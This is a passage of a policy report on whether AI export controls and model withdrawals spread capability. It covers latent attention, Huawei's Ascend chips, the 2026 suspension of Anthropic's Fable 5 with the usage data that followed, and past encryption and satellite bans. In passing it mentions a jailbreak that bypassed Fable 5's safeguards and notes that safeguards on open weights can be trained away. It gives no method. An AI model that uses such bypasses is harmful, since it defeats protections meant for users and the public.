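| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 32.8 GB | 13 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB | 8 |

With latent attention, the server can hold nearly five times as many long requests as it could if V3's cache were as large as Qwen's. Other differences between the models, such as the number of layers, also affect cache size, so latent attention alone may save more or less than this. Even a twofold saving would greatly help a developer that is turning users away, as Moonshot was in July 2026.

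Zhao and colleagues say that they designed V3 around the limits of their hardware, 2,048 of the H800 chips that Nvidia made for China. But they say latent attention addresses the gap between processor and memory speed, a problem on any modern chip. The H800 has the same memory as the H100; Nvidia mainly slowed the exchange of data between chips. DeepSeek also released V2, which already used latent attention, eight months before a surge of users overwhelmed its service in January 2025, so the shortage of machines during that surge cannot have prompted the method.

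V3's techniques for coping with slow connections are more likely a response to the controls. For example, the engineers split requests into two batches, so chips can work on one while they exchange data for the other. Such techniques are useful on faster hardware too, but a team with H800s had more reason to develop them.

### Who has adopted the method

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, traces the designs of 14 model families up to September 2026. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used latent attention in its LongCat-Flash model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 combines latent attention with a later DeepSeek method that reads only the most relevant parts of the cache. Moonshot uses a version of latent attention in a quarter of Kimi K3's attention layers.

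The survey lists only these two of its eleven leading open-weight models as using latent attention. Meta's recent Llama models, Mistral's and others still use grouped-query attention, and DeepSeek itself has moved to newer designs. The survey covers only models whose developers disclose how they work, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses the method.

The survey also supports the claim that Chinese laboratories save money by building on each other's work. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses a form of attention that Moonshot developed, and Moonshot uses one that DeepSeek developed. But methods from well-equipped laboratories spread too. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model relies mostly on Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at Nvidia and MIT developed without facing shortages from export controls.

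Other researchers have developed ways for developers to use latent attention without training a new model from scratch. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji et al., 2025) proposes a way to add it to any language model built on the transformer, the standard design. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites another conversion method, TransMLA. Both methods appeared in February 2025, nine months after V2. They could let a university or a small company save memory on an older model, but their publication doesn't show that anyone has used them.

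The known adopters could all build strong models already, so their use of latent attention did not create new developers. It may have helped more people use the results, because anyone who runs K3 or GLM-5.3 gets the saving with the model. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server with a consumer graphics card that costs about $10,000 in total, which a small business could afford. However, V3 can run on such a server mainly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, is much older than the controls, and Google researchers had applied it to language models by 2017.

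### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the best-equipped developers can reach higher levels. They write performance as p = f(i), where i is spending on compute and f describes how efficiently developers turn that spending into performance. An improvement in f produces both effects.

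Suppose a model with a certain capability costs $100 million to train, and a new method then cuts the cost of training any model by 75%. The table shows each developer's budget divided by the cost of the model. A developer can train the model if this ratio is at least 1.

| Budget | Before the saving | After a fourfold saving | After a second fourfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 4 | 16 | 64 |
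| $50 million | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

After the first saving, the developer with $50 million can train the model, and after the second, the one with $10 million can too. But by then the richest developer can afford a model 64 times as demanding as the original. It still has eight times the budget of the $50 million developer, so its advantage is as large as before.

Now suppose the developer with $50 million is Chinese and would have had $100 million worth of compute without the controls. It responds to the loss by inventing the first fourfold saving, then publishes it. It can now train the model, as it could have without the controls. The smallest developer still can't. Two developers have the capability with or without the controls, so the controls haven't spread it. They would have spread it if there were other developers with budgets between $25 million and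 $100 million, who could afford the model only by using the published method.

Publishing the method also helps the leading American developer. If the Chinese developer kept the method secret, it could afford twice the compute it needs for the model, and the American developer could afford four times what it needs. After publication, the American developer can afford sixteen times what it needs. A government that cares mainly about keeping its lead might welcome the publication, but one that wants as few developers as possible to have the capability would not.

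The effect of the controls is also temporary if somebody else would have found the same saving later. Lin and Heim describe a trend in which compute requirements halve every eight months, so a fourfold saving normally takes about sixteen months. If the controls brought the method forward by six months, they gave smaller developers six months of extra access.

Pilz and colleagues add that the leader's advantage matters less when a task has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so additional compute is of little use and smaller developers can catch up. They also say that the gap can grow if the leader raises its budget, as OpenAI did by increasing its spending from at least $4.6 million on GPT-3 to a reported $100 million on GPT-4. Savings that a laboratory keeps secret, they add, reach others only through leaks, staff who change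 jobs or independent discovery.

The example also assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Someone with $10 million gains nothing from the first saving, but if the Chinese developer publishes the weights, they can download the model and spend the money on running it. Published weights therefore matter more to small organisations than published training methods.

### Huawei's chips and software abroad

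Chips are harder to spread than methods because somebody has to manufacture each one. The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, so its AI chip business predates both the US trade restrictions on the company in May 2019 and the wider chip controls of 2022. Those restrictions have since removed much of its competition.

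Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that he thought Ascend's share of the Chinese market was larger than Nvidia's. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* notes that the company gave no data for this. Nvidia had 34 per cent and Huawei 28 per cent, according to figures from the research company IDC in Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*. Many Chinese customers still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of its less powerful RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

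Sales of Ascend chips outside China are much smaller than the announcements suggest. In June 2026, the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying the chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring. Neither report describes a completed sale.

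On 17 September Xu said that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* also quotes him as saying that the company supplies limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong", which he didn't name. Some reports took his remarks about expansion to mean that Huawei would sell only in China. Huawei's technology chief for Europe told Lupa.cz that the company has no current plan to bring its AI chips or servers there. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems to over 370 customers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, but that figure doesn't separate foreign buyers from Chinese ones.

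US policy helps explain both the demand for Huawei's Ascend chips and their shortage. Controls on Nvidia's chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips China can make. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that the price of an Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000, and that Ascend prices rose mainly because high-bandwidth memory became more expensive. Huawei's Yu Chengdong said that China's advanced chip plants could not meet the demand for both phones and AI chips.

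The November 2026 rule on rented computing will probably leave even fewer Ascend chips for export. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, the rule has made home-grown chips a priority for Chinese companies rather than a back-up plan. Xu had already said that he expected many Chinese developers to start training on the new Ascend 950DT in 2027. If they do, the controls will have produced a large new chip supplier, but most of its chips will go to customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, so few people who lacked AI before will gain access to it.

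This could change if Huawei makes more chips than China needs. Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold a copy of Kimi K3, which would take ten H200s. That might appeal to a buyer in Malaysia or Indonesia who now needs a US licence for Nvidia's best chips. But Tom's Hardware expects Huawei's large clusters to use so much power that they will struggle to compete wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD. Exports may also depend on Beijing. Lupa.cz reports that China is introducing permits for companies that want to sell AI technology abroad.

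Huawei's software can spread more easily than its chips. Programs run on Huawei's Ascend chips through a software layer called CANN, much as they use CUDA on Nvidia's. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source, which lets outside programmers inspect and improve it. DeepSeek has since published tools, including one called DeepGEMM-Ascend, that let developers write for Nvidia and Ascend chips through the same interface, according to Huxiu. This makes it easier to switch to Ascend. An engineer in Cairo can download this software, but it is of little use to her until Huawei has chips to sell in Egypt.

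## Whether users move to other developers when a model is withdrawn or costs more

Chip controls mostly restrict developers that trail the leaders. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted a leading developer when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A restriction like this could spread capability if the developer's customers move to rivals and the extra business helps those rivals reach new users.

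The leakage rate is the share of lost use that moves to unrestricted suppliers. It should count only use that moves because of the restriction. If a restricted supplier loses 100 units of use and unrestricted suppliers gain 60, leakage appears to be 60 per cent. But if they would have gained 50 of those units anyway, only 10 moved because of the restriction, and leakage is 10 per cent.

The term "leakage" comes from climate economics. If one country taxes carbon, some production moves abroad and emissions rise there. The tax may also encourage cleaner methods that foreign factories adopt, which lowers emissions abroad. In *Spill or leak?* (2014), Reyer Gerlagh and Onno Kuik added this technology spillover to a model of the world economy and found that a moderate amount could outweigh the leakage. If an AI model is withdrawn, the leakage would be users moving to models with weaker safeguards,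 and the spillover would be other developers copying better safeguards.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to fewer customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The firm calls the 12 June order the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

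The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown that night. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9.59 pm Eastern time, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order, the script got an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that was still available.

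Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, also quotes Anthropic's account of the reasons for the directive. The government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

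Within days of the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The company wrote on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai can't have trained such a large model in three days, so the suspension did not prompt it to build GLM-5.2, though it may have drawn more attention to the release. GLM-5.2 came second to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Customers who had lost Fable 5 could therefore stay with Anthropic and still use the strongest remaining model for such work.

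The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

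Fable 5 came back with new safeguards. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the new and the earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If other developers copied the new safeguards, the order would have had a benefit beyond Fable 5, but there is no sign yet that any have done so. The benefit would also be less secure for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

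### Use on OpenRouter before and after the order

The most specific evidence that users moved comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's daily data, reports that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the order to 17.6 per cent two weeks later. The share of GLM, Z.ai's model family, rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

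The zero is wrong, because the post's daily figures show that GLM-5.1, the previous version, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The published shares are close to what GLM-5.2 alone would have had. The table adds an estimate for both versions combined, calculated from the daily figures.

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic | GLM, as published | GLM, both versions | OpenAI |
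|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | about 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | about 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% | 4.5% |

Z.ai already had 6.0 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the four weeks to mid-April, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), so its share in late June was only slightly above its level in the spring. The post's other shares may be wrong too. The shares of the eight developers it lists add up to almost 100 per cent in the first two weeks, which leaves almost no room for Alibaba's Qwen, although Qwen had 12.7 per cent in April. The blog post is the only source for the June shares, because the leaderboard in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) covers only the latest day, week and month.

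Even if the shares are right, Anthropic's lost users can explain only part of GLM's growth. Anthropic's weekly use fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion, while GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion. If the government had not intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic might have grown with the market. Keeping its 20.7 per cent share would have given it 6.6 trillion tokens, about 1 trillion more than it had. Even if all of that 1 trillion had gone to GLM, it would account for only about half of GLM's growth.

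The timing also suggests that the new model was the main cause of the rise in GLM's use. Fable 5 became unavailable on a Friday night, and GLM's use did not rise over the next three days. On Monday 15 June it was 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to developers. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that new open models regularly attract a burst of testing on OpenRouter and that use then settles at a higher level. GLM-5.2 might have attracted about as much use if Fable 5 had still been on sale. The suspension could have added to that use, but the daily figures can't separate the two effects.

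Some of Anthropic's users may have gone to OpenAI, whose weekly use grew by about 0.6 trillion tokens between the second and fourth weeks. Token counts would understate any such movement. According to the blog post, GPT-5.5 used about 16,000 tokens for a task on which Opus 4.8 used 41,000 and GLM-5.2 used 42,000. If a customer moved that task from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic would lose 41,000 tokens and OpenAI would gain 16,000, so a leakage rate measured in tokens would be 39 per cent even though the whole task had moved.

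OpenRouter's customers are also unusually sensitive to price. In one week in August they paid an average of about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5, according to Tunguz (2026). Chinese developers already supplied the four most-used models in the week before Gordon's article of 16 June. In the rankings up to mid-September, none of the ten most-used models was Anthropic's, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash was fourth. Cheap models were becoming more popular on OpenRouter before the suspension and remained popular long after it ended.

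### Whether customers left Anthropic

Anthropic has a larger share of spending than of tokens, because its customers pay much more per token than most. Codesota estimates that in April the company had 12.3 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but 46.3 per cent of the money spent on them.

Two other sources of spending data, Vercel and Ramp, cover May to July. Vercel, an American software company, runs a gateway that passes requests from business applications to AI developers. Ramp, a payments company, tracks what American businesses buy. Data from Slash, a card company, covers only June and July.

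| Measure | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending through Vercel | 65% | 61% | 65.1% |
| Share of businesses paying Anthropic, from Ramp | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Anthropic's share of AI spending on Slash cards | not given | 47.6% | 67.9% |

According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), total spending on the gateway grew by 27 per cent in June. Spending on Anthropic rose by about 19 per cent from May, although its share of the total fell by four percentage points. OpenAI's share rose by 2.8 points. If the suspension fully caused both changes in share, 70 per cent of what Anthropic lost went to OpenAI. That assumption is generous, because Anthropic's share was about 61 per cent in both April and June. The four Chinese companies that Vercel counts as open-weight suppliers together took less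 than 4 per cent of spending. Any expensive work that left Anthropic therefore seems to have gone mainly to OpenAI, another closed American developer, and most of those customers would already have had access to similar capabilities.

Fable 5's own users are harder to track. In its first four days, it drew 22 requests for every 100 that Vercel's customers sent to Opus 4.8. When it returned in July, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). That proportion compares a month of users with four days of them, so it could be this high even if no early customers had left. If 100 teams tried Fable 5 in June and all came back, 900 newcomers in July would give the same proportion. Since the volume did not rise above its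 old level at first, some of the early teams probably stayed away or used the model less. They might have done so after trying it out even if it had not been withdrawn. Vercel could settle this by publishing what the original teams used in late June and in July.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows even less sign of customers leaving. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points. Among businesses on the platforms Ramp tracks that offer many models, including Chinese ones, 93.2 per cent also paid Anthropic. However, a business counts as a customer however little it buys, so these figures would not show whether a business had moved half its work to another developer.

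The figures in Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) look more like a temporary loss of share for Anthropic. Its share was 20 points lower in June than in July, and OpenAI's was 20 points higher. But total AI spending on Slash cards fell by 39 per cent between May and June and then more than doubled. Slash says occasional large payments make the monthly figures volatile.

The suspension did slow Anthropic's revenue growth. Hammond (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the limits on Fable 5, and then recovered. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. These totals don't rule out leakage, since a company can grow that fast and still lose customers it would otherwise have kept, but they make it unlikely that many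 customers left for good.

All this evidence comes from a mild case. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, so few companies depended on it. Opus 4.8 was still available, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Leakage could be much higher if a government withdrew a model that businesses had used for a year, or stopped a developer from selling any of its models.

### Precautions against another withdrawal

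A customer can respond to a suspension without moving any work, for example by signing a contract with a second supplier or downloading an open model in case it loses access again. Neither precaution would show up in usage data, since a model on standby processes no tokens. Yet a precaution can spread capability more than switching does. A ministry that keeps a working copy of GLM-5.2 alongside its Anthropic subscription can use that copy whatever the US government or Anthropic decides, even though the leakage rate is zero.

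Governments had a clear reason to take precautions. President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both American AI companies and the economies building on their models would suffer, the National Law Review reports. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no contractual remedy. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, open models as a backup and shared regional computing. They think most countries could control how they run models but could not train leading ones of their own.

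The consultant Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" non-American models, including those of Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Chinese developers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected some ambitious countries, such as those in the Middle East, to try building their own. But these were forecasts made within days of the order. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another. South Korea's state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models began before the suspension, though the suspension may have strengthened the case for it.

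Businesses received similar advice. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, warning against depending on a single model from one provider. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that companies consider export controls when they buy AI services. There is no public count of how many companies then signed with a second supplier.

The spending data suggest that businesses did not rush to arrange back-ups afterwards. Platforms offering many models are a convenient way to arrange one, and the share of AI-buying businesses that used them rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent in June, about a quarter of a percentage point a month. It kept rising at roughly the same pace, to 6.1 per cent in July (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4 per cent in August (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). Among the software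 companies and start-ups in Slash's sample that spent a meaningful amount on OpenAI or Anthropic, the share using both fell from 26.8 per cent in June to 15.4 per cent in July. Both sources mainly describe American businesses, but the order was aimed at foreigners, who have more reason to arrange a back-up. Comparable figures for foreign customers would be a better test.

### Tariffs, memory prices and compliance costs

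When a developer's costs are forced up, its model stays on sale, so users move only if the developer raises its price or rations the service. The size of the effect depends on several steps, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose chips make up 40 per cent of a developer's costs and a tariff makes them 25 per cent more expensive, so its total costs rise by 10 per cent. If it passes on half of that increase, its price rises by 5 per cent. If each 1 per cent rise in price reduces use by 2 per cent, use falls from 100 units to 90. At a leakage rate of 60 per cent, rivals gain six of the 10 lost units.

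The Vercel, Ramp and Slash reports contain evidence about some steps in this chain, but nobody appears to have measured the whole chain for an AI developer. The reports do not separate the effect of a tariff, more expensive memory or a legal duty from other reasons for changing models, so they give no leakage rate for any of these.

The American fee on H200 chips sold to China is the clearest example of a forced cost. Nvidia could have accepted a lower margin, or its Chinese customers could have paid more and either absorbed the increase or passed it on to their users. The usage data don't show which happened. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips, so the shortage now matters more to Chinese developers than the fee.

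Memory has also become more expensive, and it was the main reason Huawei's Ascend chips rose in price earlier in 2026. But the prices that American businesses pay for AI have fallen. Ramp's index of the effective price per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic announced price cuts. Higher memory prices may have kept AI prices from falling further, but competition and more efficient models evidently had a larger effect.

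Average prices are a poor guide to what developers charge, because they also depend on which models customers choose. The average price on Vercel's gateway rose by almost 20 per cent in May, but this doesn't necessarily mean that developers passed on higher costs. In July it fell by 13.6 per cent, but Vercel calculates that it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix that month. Users who can switch models by editing one line of code evidently do so often, so a developer that raised its prices could expect some of them to leave.

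Users may stay with the same developer and switch to a cheaper model. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens in July, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic. By late August, the businesses were spending more on Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released a month earlier, than on Fable 5, according to Hammond. This shows customers moving to a cheaper model from the same company, although Anthropic chose Fable 5's price and wasn't forced to raise it. Switching this way is easier at OpenAI, whose cheapest model costs about a sixth of the average price on Vercel's gateway. Anthropic's cheapest model costs two-thirds of the average, so customers who want large savings have to leave, as Vercel points out.

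Some developers ration a model instead of raising its price. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that rising costs and a shortage of compute threatened Anthropic's position, just after it had overtaken OpenAI in the share of American businesses paying for its products. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic had planned to end this arrangement after a week and charge separately for the model, but extended it twice. Willison (2026) attributes the original limits to a shortage of compute and the second extension to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk of losing users seems to have kept Anthropic from passing on the full cost of scarce compute.

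The evidence on compliance duties is one expert's judgement. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told the Financial Times that the US government's data retention rules had hampered the adoption of Fable 5. He did not estimate how much use it had lost or where that use had gone. Analysts and investors told the newspaper that price was the main reason for weak demand.

A restriction or higher cost that affects one developer should lead more users to switch than one that affects all developers. If a legal duty applies only to Anthropic's most capable model, customers can avoid it by using OpenAI's model or GLM-5.2. If memory becomes more expensive everywhere, every developer's costs rise and customers gain less by switching. They may use smaller models or ask fewer questions instead. Running an open model in-house doesn't avoid the higher price, because the customer then has to buy the memory.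 A general rise in costs could still spread capability, though more slowly, if higher prices bring new manufacturers into the market, as the price floors for memory chips did after 1986.

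## Export bans that created new suppliers, and one that did not

The first US chip controls are four years old, too recent to show what suppliers they will eventually create, but earlier American export bans lasted longer. Critics of such bans often say that three of them, on strong encryption, communications satellites and armed drones, created foreign competitors. A fourth, on selling military jet engines to China, is the counterexample, because China took about twenty years to build an engine comparable to the best American ones.

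### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software is the most similar of the four products to open weights, because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in just over two years, but it would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

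Until 1996, the US government treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. It then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer promised to develop versions with a way to recover the keys. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005) records that COCOM, the body through which Western countries coordinated export controls, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. Most members followed that decision, but the United States kept its own rules.

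In the same year, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He later wrote that he published it when he did because of a Senate bill that would have required companies to give the government access to encrypted messages. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules covered software but not printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The book exemption worked much like the 2025 exemption for open weights, since a company needed a licence to sell the program to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone.

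Foreign companies also sold encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong methods, such as Triple DES, whose keys have an effective length of at least 112 bits. The companies could use methods that were already public. Triple DES applies a published American standard three times, and the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier had published Blowfish, another strong method, in 1993.

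Some of the companies owed their start to the American export controls. Brokat, founded in Germany in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. By then encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so the controls had helped it enter a much larger business. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that diverted web traffic from browsers limited to 40-bit encryption and protected it with 128-bit keys.

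The survey probably overstates how fast the foreign industry grew. The researchers were looking for products they had missed earlier as well as new ones, and Mexico's total rose from one to six because they found five products from one company. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, also paid for part of the work.

The growth of the internet may explain most of the new products. The majority were for communications, especially secure email and private networks, which companies everywhere needed as they went online. Hoffman and colleagues did not separate the effects of the controls and the internet, though they proposed doing so in future research. American companies were also still ahead. The December 1997 survey had found 963 American products and 656 foreign ones, and a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency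 found that American software still dominated world markets.

The controls probably increased the number of companies that could make strong encryption but reduced the number of people who used it. Without the controls, Netscape and Microsoft could have built 128-bit encryption into browsers for the whole world. Instead, many foreign users had 40-bit encryption unless a bank or employer gave them something better. The 1996 study added that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software, which would have affected Americans too.

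In January 2000 the US government lifted most of the restrictions. Companies could export strong encryption after a government review of the product, although sales to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern" still went through a licensing process, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). American software companies could then offer strong encryption to ordinary users in most countries. George Washington University, where Hoffman worked, hosts a page for the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, which claims that the 1999 survey arguably led to changes in the rules. If so, the foreign companies did more to spread strong encryption by making the ban look pointless than by selling their own products.

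### Communications satellites after 1999

The United States relaxed its satellite controls in 1996, shortly before a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes of this and an earlier failure, and the government fined them heavily. Some members of Congress blamed the relaxed rules. In March 1999 a new law put commercial satellites back on the munitions list, which made them subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

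ITAR also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a European manufacturer that used them needed US permission to launch on a Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite. The European Space Agency and the French space agency paid for part of its development, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). European manufacturers could replace some American parts easily. For example, they already made the kind of amplifier that the American company CPI could export only with a licence. An Alcatel satellite flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

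The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share doubled from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, and estimates that the rules had cost American manufacturers between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory surveyed space companies, which reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales, about 17 per cent of the US total, to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006. However, the companies made these estimates themselves and wanted the rules relaxed.

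The US market share fell sharply after 1999 and then recovered. The table combines contract figures from Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, with the manufacturing revenue figures that Hoffner (2020) uses in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* to argue that critics have exaggerated ITAR's effect. Geostationary satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator.

| Period | US share | What the share measures | Source |
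|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–99 | 75% | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | Mowry |
| January–July 2000 | 38% | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | Mowry |
| 1996–98 | 63% | Manufacturing revenue | Hoffner |
| 2002–05 | 41% | Manufacturing revenue | Hoffner |
| 2013 | 69% | Manufacturing revenue | Hoffner |

Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order. Hoffner points out that much of the 63 per cent therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied, so American companies had evidently done well under strict rules before. But the same delay means that much of the revenue in 2002–05 came from orders made around or after 1999, so if the new law caused the share to fall, the fall should appear in 2002–05.

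Hoffner attributes much of the fall to the end of the dot-com boom. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large network. This could have reduced the American share as well as total sales if those companies would have bought American satellites. It explains less of the fall in Mowry's figures, because all three companies planned to use satellites in lower orbits than geostationary ones. However, Mowry's second figure covers only seven months, and customers ordered at most a few dozen geostationary satellites a year, so a few contracts could change the share substantially.

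Hoffner's best evidence is the recovery of the American share, which reached 69 per cent in 2013 while ITAR still applied. Hoffner concedes that it might have been higher without ITAR, but foreign rivals had not taken over the market. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had already abandoned its ITAR-free range. A State Department investigation had found that its most profitable ITAR-free satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained American parts, for which several American suppliers had failed to get licences.

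Little technology spread to anyone who lacked it. Alcatel could already build satellites before 1999, and the rule mainly gave it extra customers and a reason to buy fewer American parts. Chinese operators got satellites that American companies could not easily sell them, which is closer to leakage than diffusion. Europe and China were also developing their own navigation satellites at the time and had military and economic reasons to do so.

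Washington moved commercial satellites off the munitions list again in 2014. Three years earlier, the State and Defense departments had concluded that, under certain conditions, this would not threaten national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). American companies are still barred from selling satellites to China, which was the main market for ITAR-free satellites.

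### Armed drones

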